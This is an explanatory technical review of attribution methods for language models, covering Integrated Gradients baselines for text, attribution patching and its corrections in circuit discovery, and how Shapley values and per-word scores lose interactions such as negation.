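*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shifts the weight in the opposite direction from Split IG, which keeps the points near the original baseline. It averages IG over baselines drawn from the path. A point on the path contributes only for baselines that lie before it, so points near the input get the most weight. Which end of the path is more reliable depends on the model.

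### What stands for a missing word?

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-zero baseline for text isn't a valid input, but argue that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector represents the least important possible word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the embedding of a padding token, which may be all zeros, could by chance be close to that of a meaningful word. He prefers the mask token, which stands for a hidden word when models such as BERT are trained.

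His experiments show how much this matters. They cover three BERT-type models on three sets of film reviews. One measure is how far the probability of the predicted class falls after deleting the 20% of words with the highest scores. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short review sentences, the average drops were:

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (no baseline) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
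| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 |

IG easily beat gradient times input with either baseline, and switching to the mask token improved it more than switching to Discretized IG did.

Models without a mask token need a substitute. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token as a neutral default. Liu and colleagues avoid that kind of token as a filler because it can act as an attention sink, drawing a large share of the model's attention regardless of the text. Even for RoBERTa, which has a mask token, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four candidates (zeros, mask, padding and the average embedding) and warns that scores are reliable only with a suitable one.

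Recent work on images also suggests that the baseline matters more than the path. Kavak and Wachinger examined methods that replace IG's straight line with a curved path from an image generator. These methods also change the baseline, so they tested the two changes separately. With one generator, a straight path between the same endpoints scored better than the curved path in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other, 25 of 48 comparisons showed no clear difference, and the straight path scored better in some of the rest and worse in others.

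Changing the baseline had a much larger effect. In a deletion test where lower is better, IG scored 0.264 with a black image as the baseline, 0.127 with one image of random noise, and 0.090 when averaged over 16 noise images. The averaging took 16 times as much computation. Nobody has shown that random embeddings would work as well for text.

### Paths through no real word

Even with a good baseline, the path passes through points unlike any inputs the model was trained on. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of the padding token and "good" is not the embedding of any word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its path from the mask token to the real token as running through states that the model trained on, but strictly this is true only of the two endpoints.

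Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes near real words. Starting from the word's embedding, their algorithm:

1. looks up the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table;
2. picks one of them as an anchor;
3. adjusts the anchor's numbers where necessary, so that each one lies between the word's value and the baseline's;
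4. records the result as a point on the path, and repeats from the anchor.

On DistilBERT, this cut the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to about 0.23. With a padding baseline, the method beat IG in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and people who compared highlighted sentences ranked its explanations higher.

It's less clear that staying near real words caused the improvement. Distance to real words correlated only weakly with explanation quality (0.32 on average). In Enguehard's tests with the mask baseline, IG's top-scoring words caused a larger drop than Discretized IG's in all nine combinations. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from the poor padding baseline.

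Enguehard sees a different fault in IG's path. IG changes all the words at once, so the intermediate points may form a sentence with another meaning or none. His Sequential IG moves one word from the mask token to its real embedding while the others stay fixed, then does the same for the next word. Sequential IG beat IG on the deletion measure in seven of the nine combinations. Its running time grows with the length of the text, and processing 2,000 long reviews with BERT took about five days on one GPU.

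Much of that work is unnecessary if one only wants a score per word. Only one word moves on each path, so by completeness the integral equals

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

This is the single-feature ablation score. Sequential IG then rescales the scores within each sentence without changing their order. Apart from approximation error, masking each word in turn and rerunning the model would give the same ranking without gradients. Sequential IG therefore has the same weakness as ablation. It gives both inputs of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ a score of zero, while IG gives each 0.5. Its good results suggest that few predictions in these sentiment tests depended on words that can substitute for each other in this way, or that the deletion measure doesn't penalize missing them.

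### Tests on recent language models

The BERT-type models in these studies date from 2018 and 2019 and classify whole texts. IG has done worse on newer models that generate text. Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. They used 1,000 story passages and 1,000 translations, replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros, and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct next token.

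IG beat gradient times input in only three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, two of them by just 0.01. It tied in two and lost in seven, sometimes badly. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on the stories, IG scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 1.12, where higher is better.

To find out why, the researchers examined the gradients along the path for the example in which "Columbia" was the main clue to "liberal". Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, which serve as attention sinks. These gradients dominated the average, so IG gave high scores to early tokens and obscured "Columbia". In this case, the misleading gradients came from the start of the path, which Split IG keeps.

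The test doesn't show how IG performs in general, because Liu and colleagues used a zero baseline and only 20 points. They also scored each token by the length of its vector of IG values instead of the sum, which loses completeness and prevents positive and negative values within an embedding from canceling. The results also depended on the deletion method. When they replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, gradient times input kept its lead on both LLaMA models, but its large lead on Gemma-3 1B disappeared.

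IG remains mostly untested on larger models because it needs so much memory. *ICE* (2026), which evaluates how faithful token scores are, reports strong results for IG on encoder models, the family that includes BERT, but left it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more for this reason.

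## How does saturation distort the search for important parts inside a language model?

Saturation can give an important attention head or neuron a score close to zero, so researchers who rank components by score leave it out of their explanation. Changing each component and rerunning the model avoids this problem, but it takes too long on large models, so most searches start from a gradient estimate. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several fixes for that estimate, but these work well on some tasks and poorly on others.

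### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one controlled way. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a standard example in which Mary and John go to the store and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The second prompt, called the corrupted prompt, replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The output to explain is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

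To test one component, a researcher replaces its activation $a$ on the original prompt with its activation $a'$ on the corrupted one. If $f(a)$ is the output as a function of this one activation, the effect of the swap is

$$\Delta = f(a + \delta) - f(a), \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

Suppose a head detects that "John" appears twice. In the corrupted prompt no name repeats, so swapping in the head's activation from that prompt removes that information and lowers the logit difference.

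The corrupted prompt is the baseline here, which has the advantage of being real text. However, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different corrupted prompts for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits, meaning different sets of components and connections that supposedly produce the behaviour.

Each component needs its own run of the model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has a manageable 144 attention heads but 32,491 connections between components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers also usually want an average over many prompts.

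### A slope instead of a rerun

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It starts from the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

$$f(a + \delta) = f(a) + \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the slope term:

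$$\hat{\Delta} = \delta \cdot \nabla f(a)$$

Like gradient times input, this estimate fails when the output is flat around $a$.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scores edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). As an early check, the paper compared EAP scores with the results of patching edges one by one, which was feasible on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

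The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to suggest that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope alone doesn't show that, because in an ordinary least-squares fit it equals the correlation times the ratio of the two sets of scores' standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.52, so the two standard deviations must have been almost equal.

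A few outlying edges provided better evidence. As an edge's activation moved gradually from its original value to its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overstated the total change. With this kind of curve, attribution patching overestimates an effect if the original activation is on the steep part and underestimates it if the original activation is on the flat part.

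Despite the weak correlation, EAP was better than ACDC, an older method based on activation patching, at recovering circuits that people had found by hand on two of three tasks. A circuit search can work even with large errors in the scores, as long as the important edges still rank near the top.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a popular measure of how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can't go below zero, so it starts at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every edge a score of zero.

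### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position in the text by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current position and a key from the other position. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the weight on the first is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_1 - s_2)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores. Let $s_2$ be 0 throughout, and let $s_1$ be 6 on the original prompt. The first position then gets a weight of 0.9975. The slope is $w(1-w)$, or about 0.0025, so a small change to the key has almost no effect.

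Suppose the key from the corrupted prompt lowers $s_1$ to −3. The weight falls by 0.950 to 0.047, and nearly all the attention moves to the second position. The gradient estimate of the drop is the score change of 9 times the slope of 0.0025, or about 0.022, which is about 43 times too small. Starting from $s_1 = 0$, the gradient overestimates the change. The slope there is 0.25, so the estimate for a rise to 6 is 1.5, but the weight rises by only 0.4975 and can never exceed 1.

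Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. When they ranked components by true effect and by attribution patching, keys and queries made up many of the important components that the estimate ranked far too low. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly after each swap and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network:

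$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{AtP*}} = (w' - w) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the attention weights before and after the swap. If each unit of attention on the first position adds 2 to the logit difference, the formula gives −1.90 in the example above, and plain attribution patching gives −0.044. Computing the exact step for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes, because it repeats only the attention calculation.

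*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) also computes the softmax exactly when tracing why a head attends to a particular word. An earlier version of the method used a linear stand-in for the softmax, which brought irrelevant components into the circuits. The new circuits have 50% to 90% fewer edges, though other changes to the method also contributed.

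### Effects that cancel

AtP\* also includes a fix for false zeros that arise without any flat region. Suppose swapping a component directly lowers the output by 5, but later layers respond by raising it by 4, so the true effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the later layers' response by a quarter, the estimate is −5 + 5, or zero.

The repair, called GradDrop, runs one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If the response in the example runs through layer 9, blocking layer 9 leaves an estimate of −5, so the average is no longer zero.

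Kramár and colleagues highlight three serious misses that GradDrop corrected. For two of the missed components, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third component had no direct effect, so it doesn't fit this explanation.

Both repairs target scores that are too low, since these can cause the search to miss a component. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and then run activation patching down the list, so a score that is too high leads to one unnecessary run, but a component with a score near zero may never be tested. To look for remaining misses, they patch random groups of the untested components and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be.

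### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with Integrated Gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It blends the word embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

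where $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on those prompts, and $z_v$ is the input of $v$. Five blends were enough in practice. EAP-IG also works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the gradient is zero only at the original prompt and not at the other blends.

The researchers judged each circuit by its faithfulness. They kept the activations of the edges in the circuit, replaced all others with their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. A score of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

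On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gaps were largest in subject–verb agreement and in naming the category a word belongs to. In the agreement task, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. All the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first feedforward block, but EAP underrated it. Many heads in EAP's circuits also had no incoming edges, so the researchers had to remove those heads.

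On indirect object identification, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from activation patching passed 0.8.

EAP-IG also doesn't estimate the effect of swapping a single edge, because all activations change together as the prompts blend. Hanna and colleagues found that its scores correlated more strongly with activation patching than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Its ranking agreed with activation patching better than EAP's mainly for the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

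### Does the path itself run through flat regions?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG's straight path spends too long in flat regions. They followed one edge in the indirect-object task and found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model determine the path. At each step it moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt:

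$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the current point and $G$ is the model's output. The method averages the gradients at these points and multiplies the average by the difference between the two activations, as EAP-IG does.

The table shows results for GPT-2 small with 97.5% of the edges removed:

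| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, greater-than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a year so that a war or contract ends after it began. Zhang and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.7 percentage points, on the indirect-object task. The methods were much closer on some other tasks.

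It's less clear that avoiding flat regions explains the gain. A stretch with gradients near zero adds almost nothing to the average, so it mainly wastes sample points, and the evidence for such stretches comes from one edge. EAP-GP also loses completeness, the property that scores add up to the total change in output. Completeness along a curved path requires multiplying each gradient by the movement in that step, but EAP-GP multiplies them all by the same straight-line difference. Both methods used five steps, but EAP-GP took nearly five times as much computing time as EAP-IG.

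### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares such methods on the same tasks. One of its two tracks tests how well a method finds circuits, using faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. This track has two measures, CPR and CMD. CPR measures how much of the model's performance the circuits recover, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. CMD measures how far the circuits' behaviour differs from the full model's, so lower is better.

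Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran EAP and EAP-IG on six combinations of model and task from the benchmark:

| Model and task | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.64 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.086 | 0.070 |
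| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 3.29 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 0.037 | 0.043 |

EAP-IG had better CPR in all six cases, but better CMD only in the three with smaller models. On Gemma-2-2B, it was better at finding components that push towards the right answer but worse at reproducing the full model's behavior.

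*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which teams used the benchmark and improved on single methods. Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang go back to the Taylor series and ask what attribution patching leaves out. The error is

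$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + R(\delta)$$

The first term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the swap. The remainder $R(\delta)$ covers changes in the curvature, and for smooth functions it shrinks with the cube of the swap's size.

The Hessian can be a huge table, but the first term needs only its product with $\delta$. A program can compute this Hessian-vector product by taking the gradient, multiplying it by $\delta$ and differentiating the result once more. The corrected estimate is

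$$\hat{\Delta}_{1} = \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

For large swaps, the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide to the rest of the path. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the swap into $K$ equal steps and compute a new slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla f(a_k) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta$$

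Their bound on the remaining error falls with $K^2$, so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

The attention example shows why the steps matter. The table gives the change in the weight $w$ when $s_1$ falls from 6 to −3 and when it rises from −3 to 6.

| Swap | True change | Slope only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −3 | −0.950 | −0.022 | −0.122 | −0.983 |
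| −3 to 6 | 0.950 | 0.407 | 2.063 | 0.964 |

In the first row, the curve is so flat at the starting point that even its curvature is tiny, so the one-step correction hardly helps. In the second row, the curve bends upwards at the start, and the one-step correction extrapolates that bend much too far. Five steps work in both directions because they follow the curve, as Integrated Gradients does. On a perfectly flat stretch, such as the one past the threshold in $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the one-step correction is zero.

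### Results from GPT-2 to 9 billion parameters

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections mainly on attention heads. They reported the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows Integrated Gradients applied to one head at a time with ten points, which they considered too slow for the larger models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated Gradients |
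|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |

On GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in the indirect-object task. On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled after one step, as in the second row of the attention example, but fell below its starting value after five.

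The corrections reduced the error much less on factual questions, where errors of 40% to 57% remained. Curvature probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error. With enough points, Integrated Gradients on a single head must give exactly the activation-patching effect, since only that head's output is being varied. Yet on Pythia-410M the error was 18.47% with 35 points, slightly higher than with ten. Either the output has very sharp bends between the points, or the estimates and the patching runs didn't measure quite the same thing.

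GPT-2's head L4H11, which detects repeated words, is seventh in the indirect-object ranking, with a true effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a search for the top 20 heads would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected top 20 includes all of the true top 20 heads, compared with 95% before the correction.

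On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six cases. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the indirect-object task.

The largest model in these experiments has 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and Wang leave larger ones to future work. Most of their prompts also differ in only one token.

### Which scores need correcting?

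To avoid correcting every component, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which compares the missing curvature term with the estimate itself:

$$\rho = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A value well below 1 suggests the estimate is safe, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. L4H11 has a value of 1.32. The two swaps in the attention example have values of about 4.5 and 4.1, so the score would flag both.

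On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, correcting only the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, using 28% of the compute.

Activation patching gives the exact effect of one head in a single forward run, whereas the five-step correction for that head takes five forward runs and ten backward passes. The correction can save time only if many components share the same passes.

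Zhang and Wang do describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's share. But if $\delta$ contains all the swaps at once, the share of component $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top (H\delta)_i = \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term belongs in the correction for swapping component $i$ alone. The other terms are interactions with the remaining components, so the low-compute version computes something different from the formula it is meant to replace.

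### Where does the error come from?

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the component. They compared two kinds of curvature for neurons in feedforward blocks. Local curvature is the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function, $g''(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input. Network curvature is the second derivative of the model's output with respect to $z$. Across three model families, network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting with $g''(z)$ produced errors above 750%.

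This comparison leaves out a factor. With $a = g(z)$ as the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 f}{dz^2} = f'(a)\,g''(z) + f''(a)\,g'(z)^2$$

The activation function's curvature, $g''(z)$, contributes to the network's curvature only when multiplied by $f'(a)$, the slope of the rest of the network, which varies from neuron to neuron. So $g''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the network's curvature even if the first term, $f'(a)g''(z)$, made up most of it.

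Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function is the main cause of the error for these neurons. Changing a neuron's input from $z$ to $z'$ has exactly the same effect on the model as changing its output from $g(z)$ to $g(z')$. The only difference for attribution patching is that it has to approximate $g$ when scoring inputs but not when scoring outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. Researchers can avoid most of the error by scoring outputs, which takes no extra computation, whereas the one-step correction for inputs still left an error of 15.6%.

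AtP\* applies the same idea to attention by computing the nearest nonlinear step, the softmax, exactly. In Zhang and Wang's comparison on Pythia-410M's attention heads, the median error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for the one-step correction. The comparison didn't fully test AtP\*, because it scored the heads' outputs, and AtP\*'s softmax fix is for keys and queries. Head outputs come after that softmax, so their error more plausibly comes from the downstream network.

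### Learning from a few exact runs

In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use activation patching to correct the estimates. They found that the errors of many components on one prompt have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components with high, middle and low scores, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all unpatched components. It uses the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimates.

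With 256 exact runs per layer, this reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same amount of time only for exact runs on the largest estimates. It also had a lower error than the Hessian corrections at the settings tested. The reduction was 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, a model more than three times the size of any in the earlier paper. But on Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement was mostly in the smaller scores.

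The method can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. For attention heads on factual questions, this correction cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the indirect-object task, it increased that error by 52% for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. This is probably because the exact runs had favoured prompts on which a head's score was large, so the errors the method learned from weren't typical.

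## Why can one score per word not capture negation?

One score per word can't capture negation because the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates. A list of single-word scores has to divide this joint effect between the two words or leave it out.

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the words in $S$ stay in place and the baseline replaces all the others. Game theorists call the subset $S$ a coalition. The values below are invented, for a sentiment model that gives praise a positive score:

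| Words left in place | $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | +0.6 |

### What is left after the separate effects

If the two words acted separately, "not bad" would score −0.2 − 0.8, or −1.0. It actually scores +0.6, and the missing 1.6 is the interaction. For features $i$ and $j$, the general formula is

$$I_{ij} = v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing)$$

The last term is there because $v(i)$ and $v(j)$ both include the output at the baseline, so the formula subtracts it once too often. This quantity is a mixed difference, meaning a difference between two differences:

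$$I_{ij} = \big[v(ij) - v(j)\big] - \big[v(i) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Adding "not" to "bad" raises the score by 1.4, while adding "not" to an empty input lowers it by 0.2, a difference of 1.6. The difference is the same for "bad", which raises the score by 0.8 when added to "not" and lowers it by 0.8 on its own.

An interaction can also be negative. In the capped sum $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, either input alone brings the output to 1, and so do both together, so the interaction is −1. Ablating either input removes its separate effect of 1 and the interaction of −1, which cancel, so ablation gives each input a score of 0.

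For inputs that vary continuously, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. It measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes, and it is an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adding it up over the rectangle between the baseline and the input gives back the mixed difference:

$$I_{ij} = \int_{x'_i}^{x_i}\!\int_{x'_j}^{x_j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial t}\; dt\, ds$$

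For $f = x_1 x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so at $(2, 3)$ with a baseline of zero the interaction is 6.

In most networks the mixed derivative varies from point to point. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) illustrates this with "not very bad". Small changes to the embedding of "not" can change the prediction a lot, because "not" interacts with "very bad". When that embedding is moved closer to the embedding of an empty word, equally small changes have little effect. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that second derivatives taken only at the input can vanish through saturation, as gradients can.

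### A term for every group of words

"Not very bad" has three words, and three words can have a joint effect beyond those of the three pairs. The Möbius transform lists such effects for every subset of the words. Its term for a group $T$ is

$$F(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\, v(S)$$

For a single word this is the word's separate effect, and for a pair it is the mixed difference. For three words it is

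$$F(ijk) = v(ijk) - v(ij) - v(ik) - v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) - v(\varnothing)$$

The transform loses nothing, because the output for any coalition is the sum of the terms for all the groups inside it:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} F(T)$$

In the invented example, the terms are −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and +1.6 for the pair, which add up to +0.6.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) computes the transform for a version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. For "Her acting never fails to impress", the terms add up to a sentiment of +0.98. The individual terms for "never" and "fails" are both strongly negative, but the term for the pair is strongly positive. Masking "never" removes every term that includes it, and the remaining terms add up to −0.96.

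That sentence has six words but 64 terms, counting the empty group, and each extra word doubles the number of terms. Most terms are small, though. On three tasks with about 20 features each, Kang and colleagues found that a few thousand of the roughly one million terms were enough to reproduce the model's outputs almost exactly.

### How the Shapley value divides the credit

The best-known way to turn coalition values into one score per feature is the Shapley value. It imagines adding the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages this change over all possible orders:

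$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Two words have only two orders:

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| "bad", then "not" | +1.4 | −0.8 |
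| Average (Shapley value) | +0.6 | 0 |

The scores add up to +0.6, as completeness requires. But "bad" gets a score of zero, even though "not" reverses its meaning. Removing "bad" would lower the model's output from +0.6 to −0.2.

The Möbius terms show what happened. The Shapley value splits each group's term equally among the group's members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

"Bad" therefore gets its own −0.8 plus half of the pair's 1.6. Other scores treat the same interaction differently:

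| Score | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Share of the interaction in each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word on its own | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | none |
| Single-feature ablation | +1.4 | +0.8 | +2.2 | all |
| Shapley value | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | half |

Ablation counts the interaction of 1.6 twice, so its scores add up to 1.6 too much. Only the Shapley values add up to the correct total, but no row lists the interaction as a separate number.

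Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a more extreme case. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same Shapley value, even if one is much larger than the rest. The expected output is zero until every input is known, so the whole output is a single joint term, which the Shapley value divides equally among the inputs.

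Features with matching scores often behave differently in practice too. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) labels each feature by comparing its effect on its own with its effect in context. A feature is "reversed" if its effect changes sign, as it does for both words in "not bad". Other labels mark features whose effect the context amplifies, switches off or makes redundant. The tests covered eight tabular datasets and used SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's features. Among pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP scores, 45% to 57% got different labels.

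### Exclusive-or and the integration path

Integrated Gradients (IG) doesn't recover a lost interaction either. The standard example is exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. One smooth version is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

At $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the slope for $x_1$ along the straight path is $1 - 2\alpha$. It is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, so IG gives

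$$IG_1 = \int_0^1 (1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

and the same for $x_2$. At $(0, 0)$ the input is the baseline, so both scores are zero there as well. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, show this for a neural network that computes exclusive-or. IG gives the same attributions when both inputs are off, and nothing has happened, as when both are on and cancel each other. The interaction does tell the two cases apart, since it is 0 at $(0, 0)$ and −2 at $(1, 1)$.

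The output at $(1, 1)$ equals the output at the baseline, so completeness requires the two scores to add up to zero. Symmetry requires them to be equal, so both are zero. Taking more steps along the path wouldn't help, and a different path would only move credit from one input to the other.

This kind of cancellation could hide discrimination. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) invent an admissions rule that depends only on gender and department. It rejects a woman from one department but would admit a man there. Her application has the same four coalition values as exclusive-or, so gender and department both get a Shapley value of zero.

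### Too few numbers

The underlying problem is that $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions, but an attribution has only $n$ scores. With ten words and a known baseline output, ten scores have to describe 1,023 values. The Shapley value and IG are both linear in the model, and a linear rule that turns 1,023 numbers into ten must give many different models the same scores.

Such models are easy to find with two words, because raising $v(\text{not})$ and $v(\text{bad})$ by the same amount leaves both Shapley values unchanged. Raising each by 0.8 in the invented table gives a model in which "not" adds 0.6 with or without "bad", and "bad" has no effect. The interaction is now zero, but the scores are still +0.6 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

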